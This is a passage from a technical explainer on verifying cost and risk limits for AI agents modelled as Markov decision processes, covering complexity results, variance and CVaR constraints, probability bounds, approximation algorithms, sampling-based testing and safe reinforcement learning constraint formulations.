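The other entries depend on conjectures. Hardly anyone expects P to equal PSPACE, but nobody has ruled it out. If they were equal, every problem in the table outside the bottom row would have a polynomial-time algorithm, and the single-limit problem in that row might have one too. A proof that P = NP would not be enough to make the budget problems easy, because it would collapse the polynomial hierarchy to P but, as far as anyone knows, PP could still be larger.

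All of these results concern exact answers in the worst case. They rule out an algorithm that is fast on every model, but not algorithms that are fast on most models companies care about. The hard instances need costs with many carefully chosen digits, and the verifier must distinguish probabilities that may be extremely close. With 60 coin flips, a single subset changes the probability by less than 10⁻¹⁸. The task is easier for a verifier that can tolerate a small error.

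### Is a single limit easier?

For models with choices and loops, Haase and Kiefer left open whether a single limit is as hard as a combination of limits. Their technique doesn't work here because the agent's chance of success in the spending game must be large enough to compare with a threshold of reasonable length. When runs are exponentially long, each run's probability can have exponentially many zeros after the decimal point, so the threshold would be too long to write down.

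The question still seems to be open. *Positivity-hardness results on Markov decision processes* (Piribauer and Baier, 2023; final version 2024) gives the same bounds, PSPACE-hard for one inequality and EXP-complete for Boolean combinations.

The theorem by Balaji and colleagues about optimal first moves under a time limit comes closest to an answer. A time limit is a single budget, so finding the best policy for a single budget provably takes more than polynomial time in the worst case.

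Their proof extends the link between arithmetic and Markov models. It uses programs that repeatedly replace each of their numbers with the larger of two sums. In the corresponding MDP, the agent's choice represents taking the larger sum, and a fair coin toss between two next states represents each sum. After n rounds, dividing a number in the program by 2ⁿ gives the highest probability the agent can achieve of being in the target state after exactly n steps. These simple programs can simulate any computation that takes exponential time.

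This doesn't settle the question from 2015. To pick the better of two first actions, a verifier may have to compare two probabilities that each have exponentially many digits. In the cost problem, it only has to compare one such probability with a threshold, which is short because it is part of the input. A company may still be able to decide in polynomial memory whether some policy is good enough, even though finding the best one takes exponential time.

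### Refunds

Everything above assumes that costs are never negative, but a server agent might get refunds or earn money between expenses. Nobody knows whether any algorithm can decide the cost problem when costs can be negative. Haase and colleagues left the question open even for a fixed policy and only one kind of cost.

Piribauer and Baier show that if the agent also has choices, an algorithm for a single limit would solve the Positivity problem. That problem is to decide whether a sequence ever becomes negative when each term is a fixed weighted sum of the previous k terms, as in the Fibonacci sequence. It had been open for decades when they wrote, and an algorithm for it would be a major breakthrough in number theory.

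A company can avoid the problem by budgeting for gross spending and ignoring income. If it needs to budget for net spending, it can cut off runs after a large number of steps. For a fixed policy, Haase and colleagues prove that a large enough cutoff brings the computed probability as close to the true one as desired.

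## Variance limits and other risk measures

If the policy is fixed, a company can avoid the hardness of budgets by limiting the variance of the accumulated cost instead of its tail, because the variance takes about as much computation as the average. Searching for a policy that keeps the variance low is much harder.

### The variance of a fixed policy

For a memoryless policy, let μ(s) be the average cost still to come from state s, and V(s) the variance of that cost. Both are 0 once the run has ended. In every other state, with c(s, t) as the cost of moving from s to t,

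μ(s) = Σₜ P(s, t)·(c(s, t) + μ(t))

V(s) = Σₜ P(s, t)·((c(s, t) + μ(t) − μ(s))² + V(t)).

The equations for μ are linear. Once a program has solved them, every μ is a known number, so the equations for V are linear too. The squared term measures how far a single step moves the expected total.

Under "always rent", the server agent has μ(routine) = $44.44 and μ(disk full) = $344.44. With probability 0.9 the job finishes at a cost of $10, which is $34.44 below the average. With probability 0.1 the disk fills up, and the expected total rises by $310. Renting has a certain price and adds no variance, so V(disk full) = V(routine) and

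V(routine) = 0.9·34.44² + 0.1·(310² + V(routine)).

The solution is 11,864 squared dollars.

Variance is easier to compute than a tail probability because the variances of independent amounts add up. For the four possible charges of $3, $5, $6 and $7, each with a 50% chance, the variance is (3² + 5² + 6² + 7²)/4 = 29.75. We had to count subsets to find the probability of staying within $10.

Other measures of spread can be much harder to compute. The mean absolute deviation is the average unsquared distance between the cost and its mean. In *Risk-averse optimization of total rewards in Markovian models using deviation measures*, Baier, Piribauer and Starke (2024) prove that comparing it with a threshold is PP-hard, even for a fixed policy without loops, because average distances contain information about the tail. If the reference point moves from $10 to $10.50, every total of at most $10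 becomes 50 cents further away and every larger total becomes 50 cents closer. For the four charges, the average distance is $4.50 from both points, so exactly half of the subsets cost at most $10. The proof modifies the chain so that its mean falls on each of the two reference points.

### Choosing a policy under a variance limit

Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that the search for a low-variance policy is NP-hard by reducing from the problem of splitting a list of numbers into two groups with equal totals. Take the numbers 3, 5, 6 and 8. The agent's run goes as follows:

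1. With probability 1/2, the run ends immediately with a total of 0.
2. Otherwise, the agent goes through the list and chooses, for each number r, whether to add r or −r to the total.

Half of all runs end at 0, so the variance is zero only if the other half also end at 0. The numbers the agent adds must then have the same sum as the numbers it subtracts, as in 3 + 8 = 5 + 6. Replacing 8 with 7 makes an equal split impossible. The agent can then get no closer to 0 than 1 or −1, so the variance is at least 1/4. An algorithm that determines whether some policy has zero variance therefore also determines whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums.

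The coin toss at the start is essential because without it nothing in the model would be random, and any fixed list of choices would have zero variance. The negative amounts are only a convenience, since the agent could instead choose between a cost of 2r and a cost of 0, with the cost of an immediate stop equal to the sum of all the numbers.

### Policies that can't see the running total

The problem in this reduction is hard only when the numbers have many digits. For policies that look only at the current state and the time, Mannor and Tsitsiklis show that the problem is hard even when the only amounts are 1, 0 and −1. They encode the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause in a set, where a clause has a form such as "a or not-b or c".

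At the start, the run randomly either ends with a total of 0 or moves to a clause. The agent then picks one of the clause's three parts. It receives 1 for a plain variable, such as a, and −1 for a negated one, such as not-b. Next, the run moves to a state belonging to that variable. There the agent adds 1 or −1 to the total, and the run ends.

Zero variance again requires every run to total 0, so the second amount has to cancel the first. An agent that sees the running total can pick the opposite sign, whether or not the clauses can all be satisfied. Without the running total, the agent can't tell which clause it came from, so it has to make the same choice every time it reaches the state for the variable a. This choice acts as a truth value for a. Choosing −1 means "true", because it cancels the 1 from clauses that need a to be true. The agent can achieve zero variance only if these truth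 values satisfy every clause.

### Policies that can

If the agent sees the running total, a program can use the augmented model. Let z(k) be the probability that a run ends with total k. Then E[K] = Σ k·z(k) and E[K²] = Σ k²·z(k) are both linear in z. A linear program can search through every z that some policy achieves.

The variance, E[K²] − E[K]², is not linear because it includes the square of the mean. But if the company fixes the mean at exactly λ, the limit Var(K) ≤ v becomes E[K²] ≤ v + λ², which is linear. Mannor and Tsitsiklis solve this version in pseudo-polynomial time.

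Usually, though, a company would accept a range of means. The achievable pairs of mean and variance then don't form the convex set that a linear program requires. If an agent follows one policy with probability p and another with probability 1 − p, the variance is the weighted average of the two variances plus p(1 − p) times the squared difference between the means. A policy that always costs 0 and a policy that always costs 2 both have zero variance, but a fair coin toss between them has variance 1.

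Mannor and Tsitsiklis therefore divide the possible means into short intervals and solve a linear program for each. The answer may be slightly off in both the mean and the variance, and reducing the error takes more computing time. They left open whether an exact pseudo-polynomial method exists, even for finding the smallest variance with no condition on the mean. Only the zero-variance case is easier, because an algorithm can treat chance as an opponent and check, for each total k, whether the agent can force the run to end at exactly k.

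Choosing at random between actions can let an agent earn more reward within a variance limit. Suppose the limit is 1/2, and the agent can take either a certain reward of 0 or a gamble whose reward has mean 1 and variance 1. Always gambling would exceed the limit, but gambling with probability 0.29 and otherwise taking the 0 earns 0.29 on average and keeps the variance just under 1/2.

### Putting a price on variance

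Instead of setting a limit, the company can charge the agent λ for each unit of variance and look for the policy that minimizes E[K] + λ·Var(K). If deletion is excluded, a price of about a tenth of a cent per squared dollar is enough to make "always rent" better than "always pause". Investors similarly maximize the mean return minus λ times the variance.

*The variance-penalized stochastic shortest path problem* proves that some deterministic policy is always optimal for this objective, since randomizing only adds variance. That policy may still need to track the running total. Deciding whether the best score reaches a given value is EXP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists. The problem is still PSPACE-hard without loops.

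In the proof, half of all runs again end immediately, this time with a total of exactly T. The other half go through one of Haase and Kiefer's countdown-game models. If the penalty on variance is high enough, the best possible score can be reached only with zero variance. Deciding whether it can be reached then means answering their EXP-hard question of whether some policy always makes the total exactly T.

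The paper also proves an upper bound: the problem is in NEXPTIME, the exponential-time counterpart of NP. Once the accumulated cost passes a threshold called the saturation point, an optimal policy just minimizes the expected remaining cost, so the counter can stop there. The formula for this point resembles Haase and Kiefer's formula for a sufficient budget, and its value can be just as enormous.

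One related problem takes only polynomial time, which is to find the policy with the least variance among those with the best possible average:

1. Compute the lowest average cost μ(s) from each state.
2. Remove every action that would raise it. All remaining policies now have the same mean.
3. The squared terms in the equations for V no longer depend on the policy. Treat them as the costs of the steps, and minimize the average cost again.

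If renting storage cost $195, the same as the average cost of pausing the shop, the algorithm would pick renting because its variance is lower (5,188 against 24,241). At the original price of $300, pausing has the lowest average cost once deletion is excluded, so the algorithm returns "always pause", even though that policy is far more likely to exceed the $1,000 budget. The algorithm is a good way to break ties between policies with the same average cost, but it never picks a policy with a higher average cost, even one that makes a disaster less likely.

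### Losing money on purpose

An agent can also reduce variance by making its good runs worse. Suppose a job costs $0 or $100 with equal odds, and the agent can then spend another $100 on unneeded storage. If it never buys the storage, the mean cost is $50 and the variance is 2,500. If it buys the storage whenever the job was free, every run costs $100 and the variance is zero. Any variance limit below 2,500 forces the agent to waste money in some runs. If the objective instead adds a penalty of more than 2 cents per squared dollar of variance, the optimal policy is to buy the storage after every free job.

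Mannor and Tsitsiklis warn that an investor may behave the same way, seeking losses after unexpectedly large early gains. *The variance-penalized stochastic shortest path problem* gives an example in which the agent collects n units of reward with probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ and may then take one more guaranteed unit. With λ = 1, the best cut-off is to refuse the extra unit after collecting two or more. Compared with always taking it, this lowers the average reward from 2 to 1.75 and the variance from 2 to about 1.19.

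The wasteful agent also shows how a search for the best policy can get stuck. Xia and Yu (2025), in *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, use the fact that the variance of K is the minimum of E[(K − m)²] over all numbers m, reached when m is the mean of K. They guess m and find the best policy for that guess by ordinary dynamic programming, with the running total in the state. Then they replace m with the mean of K under the new policy and repeat. The score never gets worse, and the loop stops after finitely many rounds.

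It may stop at a policy that is only locally optimal. With a price of 3 cents per squared dollar, never wasting money scores 125 and wasting it after free jobs scores 100, where lower is better. Starting from m = 50, the loop never finds the better-scoring policy. Starting from m = 100, it finds it at once. Xia and Yu give a condition under which the loop always reaches the global optimum, and a standard portfolio problem satisfies it. In their experiments, the method found the global optimum for portfolios and for controlling a queue, but only local optima for managing an inventory. (For the server company, of course, missing the optimum would be lucky here, since the optimal policy throws money away.)

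The semi-variance penalizes only outcomes below the mean. Even so, Baier and colleagues show that for every penalty factor there is a model in which the optimal policy still has to refuse reward once it has collected enough. More reward in a good run raises the mean, so bad runs fall further below it and the penalty grows. With the mean absolute deviation, this problem can occur only when the penalty factor exceeds 1/2.

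Measuring shortfalls from a threshold the company sets in advance works better, because the agent can't move the threshold. Baier and colleagues find the best policy for this objective in pseudo-polynomial time, using a counter that stops at the threshold. For a model of 18 million states and a threshold of 13, adding the counter increased the number of states to 240 million, and the computation took about 40 minutes.

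They leave cost minimization to future work, but the basic construction carries over if the company adds a surcharge to each dollar over budget. Once the agent is over budget, it only has to minimize its average further cost. Unlike the cost-tail formulation, the surcharge also makes a $1 million overrun count as worse than a $1 overrun.

### Two agents with the same variance

Suppose two agents have costs measured in thousands of dollars. Agent A costs 0 or 2 with equal probability. Agent B costs 101 with probability 1/10,001 and 0.99 otherwise. Both have mean 1 and variance 1. Almost all of B's variance comes from the rare disaster, which contributes 100² · 1/10,001, or about 0.9999.

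| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 1 | 1 |
| Variance | 1 | 1 |
| Mean absolute deviation | 1 | 0.02 |
| Value-at-risk at 99.9% | 2 | 0.99 |
| Average cost of the worst 1% of runs | 2 | 1.99 |
| Average cost of the worst 0.1% of runs | 2 | 10.99 |
| P(K > 10) | 0 | 0.01% |

These agents have the same mean and variance, so no limit on those two measures can distinguish them, even though only B can ever lose $101,000. B's mean absolute deviation is one-fiftieth of A's. B also has the better value-at-risk at the 99.9% level, because that measure ignores everything beyond that point.

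The conditional value-at-risk is the average cost of the worst runs, taken as a chosen fraction of all runs. Křetínský and Meggendorfer (2018), in *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes*, argue for it because variance measures the spread without focusing on the bad cases, and so "fails to capture the risk". The table shows that the choice of fraction matters a great deal. When costs are averaged over the worst 1% of runs, B's disaster carries so little weight that B does slightly better. A company worried about one-in-ten-thousand events has to use a fraction about that small.

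### When only the final state matters

These measures can all be hard to use on an accumulated cost, but much of the difficulty comes from adding up the cost. Suppose instead that the loss depends only on the final state, with $50,000 for *backup gone* and nothing for *finished*. For a fixed policy, linear equations give the probability of each final state, and these probabilities determine the whole distribution of losses. "Always delete" loses the backup in 0.22% of runs, so the average loss is $111, the value-at-risk at 99% is zero, and the worst 1% of runs lose about $11,100 on average.

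Křetínský and Meggendorfer show how to find, in polynomial time, a policy that meets limits on the mean, the value-at-risk and the conditional value-at-risk together. Their linear program has variables for the average number of times the policy takes each action, the probability of ending in each final state, and how much of that probability belongs to the worst runs. The constraints require runs to leave each state as often as they enter it.

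The program requires the value-at-risk, the threshold at which the worst runs begin, as an input. This value must be the payoff of some final state, so one can try each of them. With an accumulated cost, there may be exponentially many values to try.

An agent sometimes has to choose at random to meet limits on both its average payoff and its worst runs. In one of their examples, the agent can take a payoff of 5 for certain or gamble on 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. It must earn at least 6 on average, and at least 2 on average in the worst 5% of runs. The certain payoff is too low on average, and the gamble averages 0 in its worst 5% of runs. An agent that gambles with probability 0.25 meets both requirements, earning 6 on average and 2.5 in the worst 5%.

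The problem becomes NP-hard when each final state has several kinds of payoff, such as money and time, with a separate limit on each. Mixing two policies can make the conditional value-at-risk worse than under either policy alone. Limits on conditional value-at-risk can therefore force the agent to commit to one action, and enough of these forced choices can encode a logic puzzle.

Even a measure built to imitate human psychology can be manageable when applied to final states. Cumulative prospect theory models how people choose between gambles, giving losses more weight than equal gains and exaggerating small probabilities. *Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory* (Brihaye, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with two bets. One wins €20 with probability 95%. The other costs €5 and pays €55 with probability 51%, €5 with probability 5%, and nothing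 otherwise. The second bet has a higher average profit, €23.30 against €19, but most people choose the first, which is safer. The safer bet also scores higher under the theory, at 11.07 against 10.19.

For a fixed policy, Brihaye and colleagues compute this score in polynomial time, up to rounding. They choose a policy by searching through the outcome distributions that the agent can achieve. This search takes time polynomial in the size of the model but exponential in the number of different payoffs, which is acceptable for an agent whose runs can end in three or four ways.

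State augmentation turns every possible total into a separate final state, so one could try these methods on accumulated costs too. If the total can't exceed some maximum, the linear programs for conditional value-at-risk then take pseudo-polynomial time. But Brihaye and colleagues note that their techniques for prospect theory don't apply to costs that add up on the way to a target. Even if the total has a maximum, each possible total counts as a separate payoff, so the running time would be exponential in the number of totals.

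## Cheaper guarantees about accumulated cost

The hardness results rule out a fast algorithm that compares P(K > B) with ε exactly on every model. A company can often manage without an exact comparison. It might instead use a budget that no run can exceed, an upper bound on the true probability, or an estimate with a known margin of error.

### Budgets that no run exceeds

When ε is 0, the size of each probability stops mattering. Only the list of possible transitions counts, and the smallest budget that works for every policy is the cost of the most expensive run. A verifier can find it with a longest-path computation, like the one that Baier and colleagues use in their work on alarms:

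1. Look for a reachable loop with a positive cost. If there is one, a run can go round it any number of times, so no finite budget is enough.
2. Merge the states of each zero-cost loop into a single state.
3. Work backwards from the end of the run. The value of a state is the largest sum of a step's cost and the value of the state it leads to.

Finding a longest path without repeated states is NP-hard in general graphs, but the first two steps leave a graph without cycles, where finding one takes linear time.

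In the server model, the agent can keep going from *routine* to *disk full* and back at a cost of at least $10 each time, so no budget is certain to hold. The company can guarantee a budget by stopping the job when the disk fills for the fourth time. The most expensive run then has four rounds of maintenance at $10 each and three pauses that lose $2,000 each, for a total of $6,040. Under "always pause", only about one run in eight million costs that much, but the budget still has to cover it, so guaranteed limits tend to be high. The company doesn't need to know any probabilities to set such a limit. It only has to be sure that the model includes every transition that can happen.

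A designer may instead want the smallest budget that some policy is certain to stay within. *Computing Quantiles in Markov Reward Models* (Ummels and Baier, 2013) solves both versions with an algorithm similar to Dijkstra's shortest-path method. The algorithm assigns each state the smallest budget that is enough from there on, working from the lowest budget to the highest. Final states get 0. Each round takes the lowest unprocessed budget r and finds the states from which the agent can be certain of reaching a state with a budget of at most r, possibly after some zero-cost steps. Each state found gets a budget of r plus its own cost.

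There are at most as many rounds as states, and the only arithmetic is addition, so numbers with many digits don't add steps. Ummels and Baier also show that a finite answer is at most the number of states times the largest single cost. For the server agent with the cap on full disks and without deletion, the answer is $940, which the agent achieves by renting every time.

The algorithm needs only one number per state because spending less is always better. Spending less is no longer always better when the agent must also achieve something, as in Haase and Kiefer's EXP-complete problem of reaching a utility target within a cost limit. The problem can be hard even when runs are short and have no loops. McMahan and Zhu consider an agent with a single state that goes through a list of optional jobs, each with a cost and a reward. Deciding whether it can earn a given reward without ever exceeding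 its budget is the knapsack problem, which is NP-complete. They also show that randomizing doesn't help, because any randomized policy can be turned into a deterministic one that stays within the same limit and earns at least as much.

With two budgets, it is NP-hard to find any policy that is certain to respect both, even if rewards don't matter. Suppose an agent must pay bills of $3, $5, $6 and $8 from two accounts that hold $11 each. It has to split the bills into two groups with equal sums, which is the same problem that made variance limits hard. McMahan and Zhu prove that approximating the best reward doesn't make this easier if the agent has to respect both budgets exactly. Polynomial-time algorithms become possible again if the agent may overspend slightly and no single cost is too large.

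### Bounds from the mean and the variance

If the company accepts a small positive ε, it can start from the average cost. An average gives some information about what a system is guaranteed to do, though Haase and colleagues warn that it gives little.

The earlier example has four independent charges of $3, $5, $6 and $7, each with a 50% chance of occurring, and a budget of $20. The only total above the budget is $21, which requires all four charges, so the true probability of exceeding it is 1/16 = 0.0625. The total has a mean of 10.5 and a variance of 29.75.

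**Markov's inequality** needs only the mean. For a cost that is never negative,

P(K ≥ a) ≤ E[K] / a.

Runs costing at least a contribute at least a · P(K ≥ a) to the average cost, so P(K ≥ a) is at most the average divided by a. Here the bound is 10.5/21 = 0.5.

**Cantelli's inequality** also uses the variance σ². For any t > 0,

P(K ≥ E[K] + t) ≤ σ² / (σ² + t²).

A total of 21 is 10.5 above the mean, so the bound is 29.75/(29.75 + 110.25) = 0.2125.

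**Hoeffding's inequality** applies to a sum of independent amounts, each with a known range rᵢ:

P(K ≥ E[K] + t) ≤ exp(−2t² / Σ rᵢ²).

The squares of 3, 5, 6 and 7 add up to 119, which gives exp(−220.5/119), or about 0.157.

All three bounds are well above 0.0625, but Markov's and Cantelli's can't be improved without more information. An agent that costs $0 or $21 with equal probability also has a mean of 10.5, and it reaches $21 in half of its runs, which equals Markov's bound. Agent B, from the comparison of two agents with the same variance, reaches Cantelli's bound. Its cost has a mean and variance of 1 when measured in thousands of dollars, and it loses $101,000 in one run out of 10,001. Cantelli's bound on the probability of that loss is 1/(1 + 100²), or 1/10,001.

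Markov's inequality can cover all of an agent's policies at once, because a linear program can find the highest average total cost among them. Cantelli's inequality takes little compute for a fixed policy, because the variance of its total cost can be found by solving linear equations. Hoeffding's inequality rarely applies directly, because an agent's costs usually depend on each other through its state, and the number of steps may be random.

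### Exponential moments

A sharper bound comes from applying Markov's inequality to e^(θK) instead of K, where θ is any positive number:

P(K ≥ a) ≤ E[e^(θK)] / e^(θa).

The exponential makes expensive runs count far more than cheap ones, and the verifier can pick the θ that gives the lowest bound. For the four charges and a = 21, the right-hand side becomes

(1 + e^(−3θ))/2 · (1 + e^(−5θ))/2 · (1 + e^(−6θ))/2 · (1 + e^(−7θ))/2.

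As θ grows, each factor approaches 1/2 and the bound approaches 1/16, the true probability.

The bound comes this close only because 21 is the largest possible total. The probability of a total of at least 18 is 0.125, but the best exponential bound is 0.344. Cantelli's inequality gives almost the same bound, 0.346.

To apply the method to a Markov chain, let m(s) be the average of e^(θK) for a run that starts in s, with m = 1 at the end of the run. Then

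m(s) = Σₜ P(s, t) · e^(θ·c(s, t)) · m(t).

These are the equations for reaching a target state, with each transition probability multiplied by a factor that depends on the transition's cost. The factors are usually irrational, but a verifier can round them up and still get a valid bound. If the chain has loops, θ must not be too large. Under "always rent", each trip around the loop multiplies the average by 0.1 · e^(310θ), which has to stay below 1.

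The same trick also makes the choice of policy independent of the running total. Having already spent c multiplies every possible outcome by e^(θc), which doesn't change which action is best. For a fixed θ, some memoryless policy is therefore optimal, as long as the averages stay finite, and a linear program can find the best or the worst one without a counter. A larger θ makes the agent more cautious. In the server model without deletion, the best policy is "always pause" when θ is below about 0.00077 per dollar and "always rent" when it is above.

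The table shows the budget that each method can guarantee with probability 99.9%. The last row uses Haase and Kiefer's general formula for a sufficient budget.

| Method | "Always rent" | Every policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact computation | $630 | $2,130 |
| Best exponential bound | $1,270 | $3,400 |
| Cantelli | $3,490 | needs a fixed policy |
| Markov | $44,450 | $44,450 |
| General formula | $83 million | $345 billion |

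Suppose the company keeps its original budget of $1,000 and ε = 0.1%. For "always rent", Markov's inequality bounds the probability of exceeding the budget at 4.4%, Cantelli's at 1.3%, and the best exponential bound at 0.58%. The true probability is 0.01%, so the agent easily meets the requirement, but none of the bounds is tight enough to prove it. A bound above ε therefore doesn't show that an agent is unsafe. The company can then raise the budget or use more compute to calculate the probability more accurately.

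### Counting visits to bad states

Markov's inequality also connects the average cost with the bad-state formulation. Charge the agent 1 for each step it spends in a bad state, and let N be the total for a run. With a = 1, the inequality becomes

P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N].

The probability of ever visiting a bad state is therefore at most the expected number of visits. We can also say exactly how much the bound overestimates:

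E[N] = P(N ≥ 1) · E[N | N ≥ 1].

The last factor is the average number of visits among runs with at least one. If no run visits a bad state more than once, for example because the run ends there, that factor is 1 and the two sides are equal.

The bound is also close if repeat visits are rare. In the four-state chain with *working* and *risky*, an agent under "always proceed" enters *risky* at least once in 1/30 of runs, or 3.33%. The expected number of visits per run is 1/29.2, or 0.0342.

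The bound is wasteful when one mistake leads to many visits. Consider an agent that leaks a password with probability 0.01% and then works for 1,000 steps in the state "leaked". Its expected number of visits is 0.1, a thousand times the probability of a leak. It fails a limit of 0.1% on expected visits, although its true probability of a leak is only a tenth of that. Another agent leaks a password in 2% of runs, but always on its last step, so its expected number of visits is 0.02. Judged by expected visits, this second agent is five times better, even though it leaks passwords 200 times as often. (If every step with a leaked password does further damage, the comparison may be fair. But then the company cares about accumulated harm rather than a bad state.)

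The simple remedy is to count only the first visit. E[N] then equals the probability of a visit. The model's state must record whether a visit has already happened, which at most doubles the number of states.

A verifier hardly needs the inequality, because it can compute that probability in polynomial time. The inequality is useful for methods that can only handle average costs, including many that train agents under safety constraints. If the limit is 0, limiting the expected number of visits is equivalent to limiting the probability of a visit, because one is zero exactly when the other is. McMahan and Zhu therefore treat avoiding dangerous states as a special case of both limits on average cost and limits that must never be broken.

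### Approximating the probability itself

For a fixed policy without loops, a verifier can get much closer to the true probability than these inequalities do, to within 1% or any other chosen percentage. The method comes from *An FPTAS for #Knapsack and Related Counting Problems* (Gopalan, Klivans and colleagues, 2011). An FPTAS, or fully polynomial-time approximation scheme, gets within a factor of 1 + δ of the right answer in time polynomial in the input length and 1/δ.

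The paper starts with the problem of counting the subsets of a list of charges that stay within a budget. For each number *a*, it computes the smallest budget that allows at least *a* subsets. To save work, it considers only values of *a* that grow by a fixed percentage. Restricting the running total to such values instead would fail, because even a tiny change in the budget can change the number of subsets by a constant factor.

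With charges of $3, $5, $6 and $7, the smallest budget that allows 8 subsets is $10. The algorithm finds this by dividing the 8 subsets into those without the $7 charge and those with it. Six subsets of the first three charges fit within $9. Two of those fit within $3, so they fit within $10 when the $7 charge is added. Every other division needs a larger budget.

For 60 charges and an error of 1%, the table has about 15 million entries, no matter how many digits the charges have, while listing the subsets would take more than 10¹⁸ steps. The estimate is never below the true count. *Approximately Counting Knapsack Solutions in Subquadratic Time* (2024) presents a newer randomized algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than the square of the number of charges.

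#### Which chains it covers

An agent's costs at different steps are rarely independent, so a second algorithm matters more here. It appears in the 2011 paper and, more fully, in Gopalan, Klivans and Meka (2010), *Polynomial-Time Approximation Schemes for Knapsack and Related Counting Problems using Branching Programs*. It applies to a chain that runs for a fixed number n of steps, with at most S listed states at each step. Step i adds either nothing or a fixed amount wᵢ to the accumulated cost, and the probability of adding wᵢ can depend on the current state.

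The algorithm works backwards through the augmented model. For each state, the chance of staying within budget can only fall as the running total rises. The algorithm can therefore divide the totals into intervals within which this chance changes by only a tiny percentage, and keep one total from each interval. It finds the ends of the intervals by binary search, without listing the totals in between. If W is the sum of all the amounts and the budget, the running time is on the order of

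n³ · S · (S + log W) · log(n/δ) / δ.

W appears only through its logarithm, so the method can handle numbers with many digits. Unlike rounding the costs, it also controls the error in the probability itself.

The method allows only one amount per step, but one can replace a step that has several possible costs with a series of smaller steps, one for each cost, so that the cost is added at the matching step. The method then covers every loop-free chain with listed states. A chain with loops has to stop after a fixed number of steps, and the verifier adds the probability that a run is still unfinished by then.

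A safety requirement needs one more adjustment. The theorem approximates the probability of staying within budget, and an error of 1% on a probability of 99.9% is ten times as large as the 0.1% that the company cares about. The solution is to add up the charges that the agent avoids. With the four charges above, which total $21, a run costs more than $10 exactly when it avoids at most $10. Applied to the avoided charges, the algorithm gives a number p′ with

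P(K > B) ≤ p′ ≤ (1 + δ) · P(K > B).

If p′ is at most ε, the agent meets the requirement. With δ = 1% and ε = 0.1%, the method can fail to recognize a safe agent only if the agent's true probability of catastrophe is between about 0.099% and 0.1%. This is compatible with PP-hardness because in the hard instances the probability is extremely close to the threshold.

The 2010 paper also shows how to draw a random subset from those within budget. The method draws from a slightly larger set that the approximation provides, then discards any subset that is over budget. Applied to the avoided charges, it produces random examples of runs that go over budget, even if such runs are far too rare to turn up in testing. An engineer could look through a few dozen of them to see what typically goes wrong.

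#### When the agent has choices

Both papers assume fixed probabilities, so their theorems don't cover the search for a policy. But the backward method seems to extend to this search when there is a single budget and the model has no loops. If the agent takes the best action at every step, its chance of staying within budget can't rise as the running total rises, so the same intervals work. And if the estimate for each action is within 1% of the truth, so is the estimate for the best action. The same reasoning applies to the lowest probability of exceeding the budget.

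If this is right, finding a nearly optimal policy for a single budget takes polynomial time when there are no loops, although deciding whether some policy meets an exact threshold is PSPACE-hard. It wouldn't help when a run can take exponentially many steps, or when the requirement is to spend exactly T, because the chance of hitting an exact total can go up and down as the running total rises.

### Running the agent many times

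A company can also estimate the probability by running the agent many times and counting how many runs exceed the budget. This works for real agents whose states nobody could list, and it doesn't require an accurate model.

Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of runs. After n independent runs, the observed share differs from the true probability by more than η with probability at most 2e^(−2nη²). For an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, n has to be at least

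ln(40) / (2 · 0.01²) ≈ 18,400.

This formula doesn't depend on the number of states, the size of the budget or the length of the costs. But an error of one percentage point is too large to verify a requirement of 0.1%.

Counting clean runs works better for rare events. If a run fails with probability ε, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/ε. A company therefore needs about 3,000 clean runs to rule out a failure probability above 0.1% with 95% confidence, and about 3 million to rule out one above 10⁻⁶. At ten cents a run, 3 million runs cost $300,000. To allow for one failure at the 10⁻⁶ level, the company must plan for about 4.7 million runs.

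These figures are valid only if the runs are independent, the tests resemble real use, and nobody changes the agent afterwards. The company also has to fix the number of runs in advance, because the stated confidence no longer holds if it keeps testing until the results look good.

Testing can help choose among a limited number of agents. About 53,000 runs of each agent are enough to estimate the probability of catastrophe for 1,000 candidates, all to within 0.01, with 95% confidence overall. Testing can't show that every policy is safe, because one agent's runs give no information about what another would do with the same permissions.

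Both formulations require the same number of runs, because each run gives one yes-or-no answer, whether the question is "did the agent lose the backup?" or "did it spend more than $1,000?" The bad-state formulation therefore has no advantage over the cost-tail formulation for a company that only tests a finished agent. It does have an advantage when the company computes probabilities from a model or searches for a policy.

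## Constraints used in safe reinforcement learning and agent monitoring

Many agents learn from experience, without an explicit model that a verifier could analyse. In reinforcement learning, a training program lets an agent try actions, gives each step a reward, and adjusts the agent's policy to increase the total reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a constraint that the trained policy must meet. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common ways to write this constraint.

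### Seven constraints

In the table, c_h is the cost of step h and ξ is the limit. The discount factor γ, a number just below 1, makes each step count slightly less than the one before.

| Constraint | Formula | Type |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average total cost | E[Σ γʰ·c_h] ≤ ξ | expected cost |
| Average number of visits to unsafe states | E[Σ γʰ·(1 if step h is unsafe)] ≤ ξ | expected cost |
| Average cost of each step | E[c_h] ≤ ξ_h for every h | expected cost |
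| Joint chance constraint | P(any state is unsafe) ≤ ξ | bad state |
| Every step certain to stay within one fixed limit | P(c_h ≤ ξ) = 1 for every h | bad state, with ε = 0 |
| Every step certain to stay within its own limit | P(c_h ≤ ξ_h) = 1 for every h | bad state if the limits are set in advance |
| Total certain to stay within the limit | P(Σ γʰ·c_h ≤ ξ) = 1 | almost-sure budget |

None of the seven constraints is the cost-tail requirement P(K > B) ≤ ε with a positive ε. With them, a designer can limit the average total cost or forbid every overrun, but can't allow overruns in up to one run in a thousand.

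Wachi and colleagues prove that some of these constraints convert into others. A limit on expected visits becomes a limit on expected total cost if every unsafe step costs 1. A limit on expected total cost becomes a series of limits on the expected cost of each step. The joint chance constraint has no exact equivalent among the constraints on expected values, but Markov's inequality implies that a limit on expected visits is at least as strict when there is no discounting (γ = 1).

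Constraints that must hold with certainty form a separate group. A fixed limit on the cost of each step is a special case of a limit that changes from step to step. An almost-sure budget can also be written as a changing per-step limit, because a run stays within budget exactly when no step costs more than the remaining budget.

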